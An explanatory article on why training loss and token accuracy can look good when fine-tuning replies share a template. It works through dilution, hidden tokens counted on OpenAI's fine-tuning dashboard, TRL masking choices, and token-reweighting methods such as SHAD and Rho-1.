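# Training loss and token accuracy when fine-tuning targets share a template: what they show about learning

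## What training loss and token accuracy measure when replies share a template

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on pairs of an input and a target reply. The model learns to predict the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning is usually the first step after pretraining, whether developers want a chat assistant, a program that fills in forms or a solver for one narrow kind of problem.

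During a run, developers mostly watch whether training loss falls and token accuracy rises. Both are averages over the tokens of the target replies, which is a problem when the replies are templated, meaning that their wording or format is largely the same across examples except for a few slots. Suppose every target reads "The sentiment of this review is positive", or the same with "negative" at the end. The first six words are template tokens, which a model can learn to predict perfectly without using the input. The last word is a content token, which it can predict well only by using the input. Both averages improve a great deal as the model learns the first six words, and they hardly depend on whether it can tell a good review from a bad one.

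### The metrics

Take an input x and a target reply of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. At each position t the model receives the input and the correct earlier tokens, and it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Scoring the model this way, with the correct earlier tokens supplied in place of its own, is called teacher forcing. The training loss is the average negative log probability of the correct token:

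loss = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A correct token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 37% costs 1 nat, and one with probability 10% costs 2.30 nats. Token accuracy ignores the size of the probability and asks only whether the correct token came first:

token accuracy = (1/T) × (number of positions where yₜ is the model's most probable token)

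The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a standard tool for this kind of training, defines the logged loss and token accuracy this way, over all tokens except masked ones (those excluded from the calculation). By default, the tool masks the input when the dataset stores input and reply separately. Every remaining token has equal weight, including tokens few people think of as part of the answer, such as the marker that ends a reply. OpenAI's fine-tuning metrics also count hidden tokens.

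Exact match is the share of examples for which the model, generating on its own, gets the answer entirely right. If each token in a 100-token reply has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole reply is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes this calculation, which people have used to argue that language models must fail at long outputs. The paper challenges the assumption that token errors are independent, and the result does depend entirely on that assumption. Suppose 100 replies of 100 tokens each contain 100 wrong tokens in total. Token accuracy is 99% wherever the errors fall, but exact match is 99% if they all fall in one reply and zero if each reply contains one.

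In place of the single error rate, Arbuzov and colleagues propose two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In this formula, k of the n tokens are "key" tokens with a high error rate, and the rest have an error rate close to zero. The formula was meant for ordinary long texts, where the paper puts the key tokens at roughly 5% to 10%. It is a synthesis of other people's findings and was not fitted to data. But a templated reply matches it almost by construction, with the content tokens as the key tokens.

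Teacher forcing also distorts these measures, because after a wrong token, scoring continues as if the model had written the right one. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) avoids a similar problem. Its task is to find a path from the center of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of several equally long branches. The hard step is choosing the right branch, so the paper asks the model only for the first node. If it had asked for the whole path, teacher forcing would have supplied that first step, and the model could have got credit for the easy steps that follow.

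### The loss in two parts

Let f be the share of template tokens in the targets. The loss then splits exactly:

loss = f × (mean loss on template tokens) + (1 − f) × (mean loss on content tokens)

Token accuracy splits in the same way. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens, 18 of them template and 2 content, and each content token has ten equally likely values. If the template tokens start at 1.0 nat each and the model begins by guessing evenly among the ten values, at ln 10 = 2.30 nats per content token, the starting loss is (18 × 1.0 + 2 × 2.30)/20 = 1.13. If the model then learns the template completely and nothing else, the loss falls to (2 × 2.30)/20 = 0.23. Token accuracy reaches (18 + 2 × 0.1)/20 = 91%, but both content tokens are right in only one reply out of a hundred.

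| What the model has learned | Loss | Token accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 0.23 | 91% | 1% |
| Template and one of the two slots | 0.12 | 95.5% | 10% |
| Template and both slots | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Four fifths of the possible drop in loss happens before the model learns anything about the task. If errors were independent and equally likely at every token, 91% token accuracy would imply an exact match of 0.91²⁰, about 15%. The two-rate formula, with k = 2, an error rate of 90% on the slots and zero elsewhere, gives the correct 1%. A longer template makes the loss and token accuracy look even better. With 198 template tokens around the same two slots, guessing yields a loss of 0.023 and a token accuracy of 99.1%, while exact match stays at 1%.

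In this imaginary dataset, 0.23 is the no-input loss, the lowest loss a model can reach on the targets without using the input. This loss depends on how often each value occurs as well as on the length of the template. If one of the ten values fills each slot 55% of the time and the other nine share the rest equally, a model that always predicts the most common value has a token accuracy of 95.5%. That is the same accuracy as in the middle row of the table, where the model had learned one of the slots.

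Finished outputs show the same gap between form and content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a specification for a JSON object (machine-readable text with named fields). GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, returned valid JSON that met the specification 99.3% of the time. It filled 79.8% of the fields with the correct value and got the whole object right 46.9% of the time. The company behind the benchmark has a model in the ranking, but that matters little here because every model near the top shows the same gap. These results don't come from fine-tuning, but they show that a model can score almost perfectly on form and still get many values wrong.

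### Why the curve falls fast and then flattens

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains these models, computes for each example the change in the model's parameters that would lower the loss fastest (the gradient), adds these up over the examples and takes a small step in the combined direction. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) works out what happens when the examples' gradients point in similar directions. To a first approximation, one step lowers the loss by the learning rate times the squared length of the combined gradient. If m examples each contribute a gradient of length 1, that squared length is m when the gradients are at right angles to one another and m² when they are identical, which for a hundred examples is 100 and 10,000.

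Training on template tokens is close to training on identical examples. Every example pushes the model towards the same word after the same preceding words, so the pushes add up. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the ease of learning such tokens to their repetition across samples.

Chatterjee's evidence comes from a small network that classified handwritten digits. Shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images made the examples agree less, and the network learned more slowly as more labels were shuffled. Within a dataset, it learned the images with intact labels sooner than those with wrong labels. This supports the hypothesis in a setting much simpler than a language model with billions of parameters, although gradient vectors add in the same way in both.

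The flattening occurs because tokens the model already predicts with confidence produce almost no gradient. A model gives each candidate token k a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities p(k). *Weak-Driven Learning*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning, gives the gradient of a token's loss with respect to the logit of k as p(k) − 1 if k is the correct token and p(k) if it is not. Once the model gives a template token a probability near 1, both expressions are near zero.

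For content tokens, by contrast, each value in the ten-value example is correct in a tenth of the replies, where its gradient is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and wrong in the rest, where its gradient is +0.1. These gradients cancel exactly over the whole dataset. Each example still produces a large gradient, but favouring the same value for every input doesn't lower the loss. To lower it, the model has to tie the value to some feature of the input, and only examples that share that feature have gradients that favour the same change.

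How long a model takes to learn to fill the slots correctly depends on what it learned in pretraining. A model that can already recognise an angry review may fill the sentiment slot correctly within a few steps. Its loss curve will fall fast and flatten, like that of a model that has learned only the template, but at a lower level. The shape of the curve alone therefore can't show whether a model has learned more than the template.

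Measurements of single tokens fit this account. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens through more than a hundred pretraining runs, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stays flat, drops over a short interval and levels off, so the token affects the slope of the average loss only around the time of its own drop. In their data, the drops are spread over the whole of training and the average declines smoothly. With a templated fine-tuning set, most of the drops would come at the start.

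Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed the plateau directly on content tokens. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and measured the loss only on the facts, such as a birthplace or an employer. The loss dropped quickly to the level an ideal model would reach using only how common each birthplace is, with no information about individuals. It stayed there for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, before the models began to learn each person's birthplace.

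### Dilution

Each content token has a weight of 1/20 in the loss for the 20-token reply and 1/200 for the 200-token reply. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, a 2026 study of long reasoning data, uses the term "dilution effect" for cases where many easy tokens lower an average.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this problem for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) If a model of the usual type copies some string confidently at every length, then for every large enough length there is another string that it fails to copy, with an average loss almost as low. The paper tests this with a row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. As the row grows, the model's predictions for the two inputs become nearly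 identical and it gets the final digit wrong, but the loss from that error is averaged over the whole row. The gradient also shrinks, so more training on the failed string does not correct the error. A small model trained on the task and Google's Gemma 3 4B both followed this trend, though Gemma's results were noisier. The theorem concerns lengths that grow without limit, and few fine-tuning targets are long enough to approach that limit.

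For replies of ordinary length, dilution probably makes the loss curve harder to interpret more than it harms learning. Once the template tokens stop contributing, nearly all of the remaining gradient comes from the content tokens, and common optimisers such as Adam scale small gradients back up. Still, some researchers prefer not to rely on this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, a 2025 paper, objects that the standard loss weights all tokens equally although only a few decide whether an answer is correct. *Agentic Graph Token Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on models that read graphs, multiplies the loss on answer tokens by 20 to keep the surface format from "crowding out the decision". In the 20-token example, that would raise the content tokens' share of the total weight from 10% to 69%.

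### Two shortcuts, and how they differ from learning the task

Shortcut memorisation is any reduction in loss achieved without learning the relation between input and answer. Semantic learning is learning that relation, and correct answers to new inputs and new wordings are evidence of it. Both definitions are based on what an observer can test, not on what happens inside the model.

A model can take the shortcut in two ways. It can learn the template, as in the worked example, or it can memorise which answer goes with each training input. A model that has learned only the template has a loss of 0.23 on both the training examples and held-out examples (ones kept back from training), because the held-out replies share the template. A model that has memorised the training examples can reach a training loss of zero, a token accuracy of 100% and perfect exact match on the training inputs. On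 held-out inputs it does no better than chance and often gives wrong answers high probability, which pushes its held-out loss above 0.23. Comparing training and held-out loss, the usual check for overfitting, can therefore reveal that a model has memorised its training examples, but not that it has learned only the template.

Chatterjee's network could memorise in this sense, since it reached 100% training accuracy even when all the image labels were shuffled and there was no relation left to learn. Xu and colleagues saw a small language model memorise partway through training. They trained a 1.6-million-parameter model from scratch on their graphs and typically saw two stages. First the model learned to name any neighbour of the central node, which is right one time in k when there are k branches. In some runs it then learned to trace the path, and accuracy on new graphs jumped to nearly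 100%. In the others, training loss kept falling while loss on new graphs rose and accuracy on them stayed at one in k. The model was memorising graphs, and because each graph numbers its nodes at random, what it memorised didn't help with new ones.

The first stage also shows that the border is not perfectly sharp. The model must read the graph to name a neighbour of the central node, so it has learned something from the input, though not what the task requires.

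Testing with new wordings also matters because a model might recall a fact only as the continuation of one particular sentence. Zucchet and colleagues ruled this out by holding some sentence patterns out of training for each invented person and testing the model on those.

### Why people watch these metrics anyway

Training loss and token accuracy take almost no extra computation, because a training step already computes the probabilities of the target tokens. Exact match takes much more, because the model has to write out its answers. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) tested models on competition mathematics by sampling 16 answers per problem, each up to 30,000 tokens long, which would be impractical to repeat every hundred steps. The paper also found that token accuracy on the training data was a useful signal of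 when further passes over the data had stopped helping.

The loss is also continuous. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that abilities which seem to appear suddenly as models grow may look sudden because of the choice of metric, because exact match jumps where the loss and the token probabilities change smoothly. The same can happen in the worked example. If the probability of the correct value in each slot rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong value stays at 40%, the loss falls from 0.23 to 0.12. Token accuracy doesn't change, and neither does exact match if the model always writes its most probable token.

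Training minimises the loss, so a loss that does not fall is a good indication of a fault in the data or the settings. A low enough loss can also be evidence of semantic learning. Zucchet and colleagues point out that, for their biographies, a model whose loss is below the no-knowledge level must have learned something about individuals. The same reasoning applies to a held-out loss below the no-input loss, provided that the developer has an estimate of the no-input loss, which most dashboards do not supply.

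## One-word answers: a dashboard on which guessing scores 83%

When the answer is random, nothing in the input helps predict it, and the no-input loss is easy to calculate. Jorio Cocola and colleagues, in a project with Owain Evans, used random answers to find out how OpenAI computes the metrics it shows to customers who fine-tune its models. The metrics from their own runs had not matched the published definitions.

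They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on four datasets of about 6,000 conversations each. Every reply consisted only of a single-token colour name, drawn with equal frequency from a set of two, three, five or six colours, one set per dataset. With two colours, a model that has learned only which colours occur is right half the time, so token accuracy should settle near 50%. On OpenAI's dashboard it settled near 83%.

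### Two hidden tokens

The researchers concluded that OpenAI counts two tokens besides the visible one, and that the model predicts both almost perfectly. Their validation set was a single conversation, so if there are n extra tokens and the model always gets them right, a wrong colour gives an accuracy of n/(n + 1). One extra token would give 0.50 and three would give 0.75. The observed accuracy was 0.67, so n is 2.

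The values for pure guessing follow from this. Among k colours, the model is right with probability 1/k, and the accuracy on that reply is then 1. Otherwise it is 2/3. On average:

accuracy = (1/k) × 1 + (1 − 1/k) × 2/3 = (2 + 1/k)/3

A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/k has a loss of ln k on the colour and about zero on the other two tokens, so:

loss = (ln k)/3

| Colours | Chance of a correct guess | Accuracy shown | Loss on the colour alone | Loss shown |
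|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.78 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.73 | 1.61 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.72 | 1.79 | 0.60 |

The measured curves levelled off around these values in all four datasets. This is a fairly demanding test, because a different number of extra tokens would change both the level of the curves and the spacing between datasets. With one extra token, accuracy would range from 0.75 for two colours down to 0.58 for six. The loss is a further check, because it would be higher than (ln k)/3 if the model were at all unsure of the extra tokens.

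We can only guess what the two tokens are. One is probably the marker that ends the reply, and the other some special token, which may not come after the visible text. The researchers confirmed the pattern for GPT-4.1 and saw it in preliminary runs on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano, but they did not test longer replies. If longer replies also have only two extra tokens, those tokens will have little effect on accuracy. In the previous section's 20-token example, they would raise the accuracy of a model that knows only the template from 91% to 92%.

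### Reading the dashboard

For one-token answers, a developer can undo the distortion by multiplying the loss by three and converting the accuracy:

actual accuracy = 3 × accuracy shown − 2

A displayed accuracy of 90% therefore means that 70% of the answers are correct, and a model that gets every answer wrong still scores 67%. On yes-or-no questions, the gap between guessing and a perfect score shrinks from 50 points to 17.

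Unbalanced answers make guessing look even better. If 90% of the correct answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" shows an accuracy of 97%. Its loss can be as low as 0.11, compared with 0.33 on the answer token alone.

The curve is also noisy. The batches in the colour experiment held about eight conversations, so with two colours, the displayed accuracy of a guessing model has a standard deviation of about 6 points across batches. All eight guesses are right in one batch out of 256 on average. Two passes through 6,000 conversations take about 1,500 batches, so a guessing model would show 100% accuracy in roughly six of them.

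The official documentation doesn't help much. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide for its own service, which also offers GPT-4.1, gives the usual definition of token accuracy and an example with three replies of two tokens each. One token is wrong, so the accuracy is 5 out of 6, or 0.83, which matches the figure for guessing between two colours only by coincidence. If two hidden tokens per reply also counted, the accuracy would be 11 out of 12, or 0.92. Microsoft mentions no such tokens, but the colour experiment ran on OpenAI's platform, which may count differently. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* shows a saved model with a token accuracy of 0.874 but doesn't define the metric. It tells developers to set up a separate evaluation before fine-tuning.

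OpenAI's older fine-tuning service also reported "sequence accuracy", the share of replies in which every token was right, which would have avoided the problem. In *Loss Function in Fine Tuning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the old documentation, which gave the same example of three two-token replies, with a token accuracy of 5/6 and a sequence accuracy of 2/3. For one-word answers, sequence accuracy is 50% when the model guesses between two colours, however many predictable tokens come with the word. Someone fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo started the thread because they could not find out how OpenAI calculated the loss, and the person who replied could only guess how the newer service did it.

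This dashboard will soon matter less. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. But every fine-tuning tool has to choose which tokens to count, and that choice can matter far more than it does with two hidden tokens.

### Choosing which tokens to count

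In TRL, the open-source library that contains the SFT Trainer, developers can make this choice themselves, because both metrics leave out masked tokens. The trainer masks the prompt by default only if the dataset stores it separately from the reply. If each example is a single list of messages, the trainer counts the whole conversation by default, including the system's instructions and the user's question, according to Hugging Face. The `assistant_only_loss` option limits the count to the assistant's turns.

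A developer who overlooks that option can get a very high accuracy for nothing. Suppose every conversation in the two-colour dataset contains the same 27 tokens of instructions and formatting before the reply. The same model, guessing just as before, then has any of these results:

| Tokens counted | Token accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The colour | 50% | 0.69 |
| The colour and 2 fixed tokens | 83% | 0.23 |
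| The colour, 2 fixed tokens and 27 tokens of fixed prompt | 98% | 0.02 |

Even "the assistant's turn" has no obvious boundary. Chat models receive a conversation as one long string, with markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* describes which of these markers TRL counts as part of the assistant's turn for various model families. For LFM2, TRL leaves out the header that announces the assistant, because the model never has to generate it, but includes the end-of-turn marker and the line break after it, because the model must learn to stop. If the line break is a separate token, a one-word reply again has two fixed tokens, and guessing between two colours again scores 83%.

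Other formats add more fixed tokens. In the Qwen3 example in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, a reply without reasoning still begins with a pair of thinking tags with nothing between them. If that empty block takes four tokens and they all count towards accuracy, guessing between two colours scores 93%. There are good reasons to train on these tokens, since a model that doesn't learn to end its turn is useless in practice, but accuracy on them doesn't measure whether the model knows the colour.

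TRL also accepts a mask that the developer writes by hand, token by token. Masking a token in the training data also stops the model from learning to produce it, but masking it in the evaluation set does not. A developer can therefore train on the full reply and measure accuracy on the colour alone by masking the other tokens in the evaluation set.

### Giving prompt tokens a partial weight

Masking either counts a token fully or ignores it. OpenAI once offered an intermediate setting that multiplied the loss on prompt tokens by a small weight, 0.01 by default. Its documentation suggested this could stabilise training when replies were short. OpenAI dropped the setting in January 2024. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tested whether it had helped.

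Huerta-Enochian and Ko fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets, using ten weights from 0 to 1, and tested the 60 resulting models on 13 benchmarks. In two of the datasets, the replies were several times longer than the prompts, and the weight made no detectable difference. In the third, the replies averaged 15 tokens and the prompts 179. They had built this dataset mostly by reversing ordinary examples, so that the model received an answer and had to predict the question. For this dataset, the weight had a statistically significant effect on benchmark scores, and the estimated optimum was 0.24.

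At that weight, prompt tokens account for about three quarters of the total weight in the loss. The loss a developer sees during training then mostly measures how well the model predicts prompts. The resulting models still did better than those trained on the replies alone, so the best loss for training isn't necessarily the best one for monitoring progress.

The optimum of 0.24 is an average over benchmarks whose best weights differed widely. On four tests with multiple-choice questions or short answers, the best weights were between 0.01 and 0.1, and the gain was less than 2 percentage points. On two tests that required long replies, the best weight was close to 1, and the gain was around 20 points.

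Stability does not seem to be the reason, since the training loss fluctuated more with small weights than with none. To test for memorisation, Huerta-Enochian and Ko gave the models 10,000 prompts from the short-reply training set and compared their output with the targets using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. Models trained with weights up to about 0.1 scored near 80, which the researchers interpreted as memorisation of most of the data. Scores fell with larger weights. Some of the overlap may come from questions that are easy to guess from their answers, but that would not explain the fall.

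Less memorisation could account for the large gains on long replies, but not for the small gains at weights of 0.01 to 0.1, where the models were still memorising. For those, the paper cites a different measurement, which showed that the fine-tuned parameters stayed closer to their pretrained values at small weights. Each setting had only one run with one random seed, so an improvement of a point or two on a single benchmark means little by itself. The overall pattern did reappear on short-reply versions of two other datasets and with Llama 3 8B.

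### Lower token accuracy with better instruction-following

Changing the training data can also move token accuracy and the quality of a model's output in opposite directions. In *Inverse correlation during in-training evaluation*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a developer describes four fine-tuning runs with TRL. Three added examples from a general instruction dataset, equal to 5%, 18% or 50% of the original data. Developers often do this to keep a model from forgetting what it could do before. The developer tested all four models on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as writing exactly four bullet points. A reply passes only if it follows every instruction in the prompt.

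During training, the run with 5% extra data had much lower token accuracy than the other runs but followed instructions better. The developer had expected lower token accuracy to mean more mistakes in following instructions. Someone who replied to the post argued that the two results are compatible, because token accuracy compares each prediction with one reference reply, while IFEval accepts any reply that obeys the instructions. A model can match the reference wording less often and still follow instructions better, especially if the extra data teaches it to follow such instructions.

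A more mundane explanation is that the four runs may have been predicting different tokens, as they would if the developer measured token accuracy on the training data. Varied, conversational replies are harder to predict than uniform ones, so adding them can lower the average even if the model predicts the original replies as well as before. But this would not explain why the run with 5% extra data had lower token accuracy than the runs with 18% and 50%.

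This is only anecdotal evidence from four runs, which the person who replied could only partly reproduce. The ranking also changed once training was over. The run with 50% extra data then came first on IFEval with 67.5%, the runs with 5% and 18% got 66%, and the run with none got 61%. With 541 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The top run beat the middle two by about eight prompts, which could easily be chance, but it beat the last by about 35, which is harder to dismiss.

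## Tool-use transcripts: separating boilerplate from task content

The tokens that carry the answer are often harder to identify in tool-use transcripts than in one-word answers. These transcripts record a model handling a request by calling external functions, such as a weather service or a shop's catalogue, and developers fine-tune models on them to build agents. In one common format, each step has a "Thought" field for the model's reasoning, an "Action" field for the function's name and an "Action Input" field for its arguments. The field labels are the same every time, and much of the prose in the Thought field also follows a pattern.

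Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, noticed that training loss on tool-use transcripts quickly fell to a low value while the model was still poor at the content. The loss was 0.04 on the format and 0.54 on the content. The format was the easiest part to learn and the reasoning the hardest, with function names and arguments in between. They rewrote the transcripts as ordinary conversation and taught the format through separate examples. This raised the score of a Llama 2 7B model on T-Eval, a tool-use benchmark, from 61.8 to 64.9. Halving the number of format examples raised it further, to 65.9, whereas halving the number of reasoning examples lowered it to 63.8.

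Nine months later, Ye and colleagues published the first detailed treatment of the rest of the template, the stock phrases that connect one thought to the next. In one of their transcripts, a user wants to know the most popular genre in a media tool. Its tokens fall into three groups:

| Kind of token | Examples |
|---|---|
| Format | "Thought:", "Action:", "Action Input:", the braces around the arguments |
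| Connecting phrases | "Based on the user's request", "By doing so", "This way" |
| Task-specific | "most popular genre", "list_genres_for_media_group" |

Ye and colleagues call the format tokens and connecting phrases "boilerplate" and the task-specific tokens "reasoning tokens". These correspond roughly to template and content tokens. A regular expression can find "Action:" easily, but connecting phrases vary too much to find this way. People can also disagree about how to classify them, since "should call" may express a decision or just be the usual way to begin the sentence.

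Ye and colleagues tracked each group's loss during ordinary fine-tuning, on test questions that the model got wrong. They interpret the curves as showing that the model overfits the boilerplate and learns too little of the rest. The choice of questions weakens this evidence, because a model's loss on the content tokens is usually high when it fails a question. The contrast would probably be smaller across all test questions.

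The model's outputs are more direct evidence. In Nexus, a benchmark whose tasks differ from the training data, the model is instructed to output only a function call. The model trained with ordinary fine-tuning wrote "Function Call:" before its answers and added an explanation beginning "Based on the user's query". In one case, the user had asked about Windows 10 but the explanation was about Linux. The model had learned the template well enough to use it even against the instructions.

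### Finding template tokens by shuffling

Ye and colleagues find the boilerplate automatically with a method called SHAD (Shuffle-Aware Discriminator):

1. Take 1% of the training examples and shuffle the replies, so that inputs no longer come with their own replies.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on these mismatched pairs.
3. Return to the correctly matched data and compute the loss of every reply token under both the copy and the original model. If the copy's loss is higher, label the token as reasoning. Otherwise, label it as boilerplate.

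The label therefore depends only on the sign of this difference:

loss difference = loss after shuffled training − loss before

In the shuffled pairs, the input is unrelated to the reply, so the copy can lower its loss only by learning what the replies have in common. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats per token on "Based on the user's request", because it would have begun the reply differently. After training on many replies that start this way, the copy's loss on the phrase falls to 0.1. Suppose also that the original model has a loss of 0.3 on a city name, because the name appears in the user's question. The copy has learned to ignore the question, so its loss on the name rises to 4. The copy's loss on each token is therefore a rough estimate of the no-input loss for that token.

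### Where the labels go wrong

Some of SHAD's labeling mistakes come from teacher forcing. When the copy predicts the Action field, its context includes the correct Thought field, which usually names the function already. The copy can repeat the name without using the input, so SHAD labels the name as boilerplate. The label is partly reasonable because the second mention adds no information, but the software runs the function named in the Action field, so a mistake there ruins the call.

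Shared parts of names cause a similar problem. In "smart_phones_for_amazon_api_v2", SHAD labelled only "smart_phones" as reasoning, probably because many function names in the data have the same ending. The call still fails if the ending is wrong.

Using the original model as the baseline causes a more serious problem. In the earlier example of a slot with ten equally likely values, guessing gives a loss of 2.30 nats. A model that hasn't learned which ten values are allowed might start at 5 nats. Shuffled training teaches it the list, so its loss falls to 2.30 and SHAD labels the slot as boilerplate, even though filling it correctly is the whole task. SHAD can recognise a content token only if the original model already uses the input to predict it better than the copy can by guessing. Tool-use data mostly meet this condition because the function names and many of the arguments are in the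 input, but a classification task with unfamiliar labels might not.

Ye and colleagues checked SHAD's labels on format tokens, which a regular expression can identify. SHAD mislabelled 0.82% of them in ToolBench and 2.62% in APIGen, their two tool-use datasets. These low error rates suggest that SHAD recognises format tokens, but they don't show whether it also mislabels content as boilerplate, since a method that labelled every token as boilerplate would have an error rate of 0%. Ye and colleagues had no reliable human labels for connecting phrases or content tokens. They also warn that SHAD may fail when the boilerplate varies a lot between examples.

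### Giving more weight to the harder group

Once SHAD has sorted the tokens, Ye and colleagues fine-tune the model with a loss that weights the two groups separately. If L_b is the loss on boilerplate and L_r the loss on reasoning tokens, then:

loss = w_b × L_b + w_r × L_r

w_r = exp(L_r/τ) / (exp(L_b/τ) + exp(L_r/τ)),  w_b = 1 − w_r

This function, a softmax, gives more weight to the group with the higher loss, and a lower temperature τ strengthens the effect. With losses of 0.1 on boilerplate and 1.1 on reasoning, the reasoning tokens get 73% of the weight at τ = 1 and 88% at τ = 0.5. As the model learns the content, the gap between the losses narrows and the weights move back towards one half each. If the model starts to forget the format, the weight on boilerplate rises again.

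The experiments used two of Meta's 2024 models, LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3.1-8B. The training data contained about 28,000 tool-use examples and 93,000 ordinary conversations. Two of the four benchmarks resembled the tool-use data, and the other two, T-Eval and Nexus, did not.

| Method | LLaMA3-8B, average | LLaMA3-8B, Nexus | LLaMA3.1-8B, average | LLaMA3.1-8B, Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.5 | 14.0 | 55.4 | 19.5 |
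| SHAD, softmax weights | 59.3 | 27.8 | 60.0 | 32.0 |
| SHAD, fixed weights | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.5 | 28.9 |
| Regular expressions, fixed weights | 44.5 | 6.5 | 49.3 | 14.3 |
| Regular expressions, softmax weights | 49.6 | 12.4 | 50.2 | 16.2 |
| Rho-1 (described below) | 48.7 | 19.0 | 52.0 | 26.0 |

Nexus accounts for half of the average gain on LLaMA3-8B and two thirds of it on LLaMA3.1-8B. LLaMA3.1-8B's score on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark close to the training data, rose only from 89.3 to 89.4. Reweighting therefore helped most when the task format differed from the training format.

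Some of the Nexus gain may come from dropping the template, and some from better answers. In one published example, both models wrote the same correct call, but the ordinarily fine-tuned one surrounded it with unwanted text. In another, where the user asked for nearby restaurants, the ordinarily fine-tuned model passed the words "my location" to the search function, while the reweighted model called another function to look up the user's location. The benchmark score doesn't show how common each kind of improvement was.

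Reweighting also lowered the training loss on reasoning tokens and left the loss on boilerplate about the same. The lower loss alone doesn't rule out memorisation of the training examples, but the results on T-Eval and Nexus make that explanation less likely.

### Why discounting the format made things worse

Regular expressions find the format tokens almost perfectly, but when fixed weights were used to discount these tokens in the loss, both models did worse on all four benchmarks than after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the trouble with ordinary fine-tuning is not simply that format tokens take up too much of the loss.

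Ye and colleagues explain that regular expressions leave the connecting phrases in the same group as the content. This would account for the gap between regular expressions and SHAD, but it doesn't fully explain why regular expressions did worse than no reweighting at all. When the format is given less weight, the connecting phrases gain influence along with the content. The model was already using these phrases where they didn't belong, and it may then learn them even more thoroughly.

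Another possible explanation is that the models learned the format less well, since a missing brace can make a whole call unreadable. Discounting format tokens also gains little once the model has learned them. But discounting them can't be the full explanation, because SHAD also puts more than 97% of the format tokens in the discounted group, and it improved the results.

The choice of tokens seems to matter more than the weighting formula. SHAD with fixed weights beat ordinary fine-tuning on average, but selecting tokens with regular expressions and using softmax weights did not. A badly chosen constant may have hurt the regular expressions when the weights were fixed, but it can't explain their poor result with softmax weights. A developer who just lowers the weight on brackets and field names therefore has no good reason to expect a better model.

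### Choosing tokens with a reference model

*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier method for continued pretraining on large amounts of text. The paper tracked the loss on individual tokens while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical web pages. The loss stayed low for 51% of tokens, fell markedly for only 26%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%.

They concluded that much of the training was wasted, and proposed to train only on tokens that the model can still learn. First they train a reference model on a small, high-quality dataset. Then they compute each token's excess loss:

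excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

The model trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss, which is its own loss on a token minus a reference model's loss. These are 60% of tokens for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for a 7-billion-parameter one. A token with high loss under both the trained model and the reference model is probably noise, and one with low loss under both has already been learned. Training this way raised the smaller model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 21.6 to 38.1 and the larger one's from 55.8 to 66.2.

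On templated data, selecting tokens by excess loss can favor boilerplate. A reference model quickly learns the template, so template tokens have a high excess loss when the main model starts training. Lin and colleagues' version should correct itself, because the excess disappears once the main model has learned the template. Ye and colleagues trained the reference model on 5% of the same data, kept the tokens whose loss had fallen from high to low and masked the others. In tool-use data, many of the kept tokens are probably boilerplate. With this masking, LLaMA3-8B's score on StableToolBench, which closely resembles the training data, fell from 43.1 to 24.5, although its Nexus score rose.

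SHAD also compares losses under two models, but it uses the result in the opposite way. Its second model learns from mismatched pairs, so SHAD gives less weight to tokens whose loss falls.

### Weighting tokens by the model's own confidence

Other methods need no second model, because they set the weight of a token from the prediction of the model in training. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study a family of losses for a correct token with probability p:

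loss = (1 − p^α)/α

This loss approaches the usual −log p as α approaches 0, and equals 1 − p when α = 1. The size of its gradient on the correct token's logit is p^α × (1 − p), so the usual loss has its largest gradients on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, where the gradient of 1 − p is close to zero.

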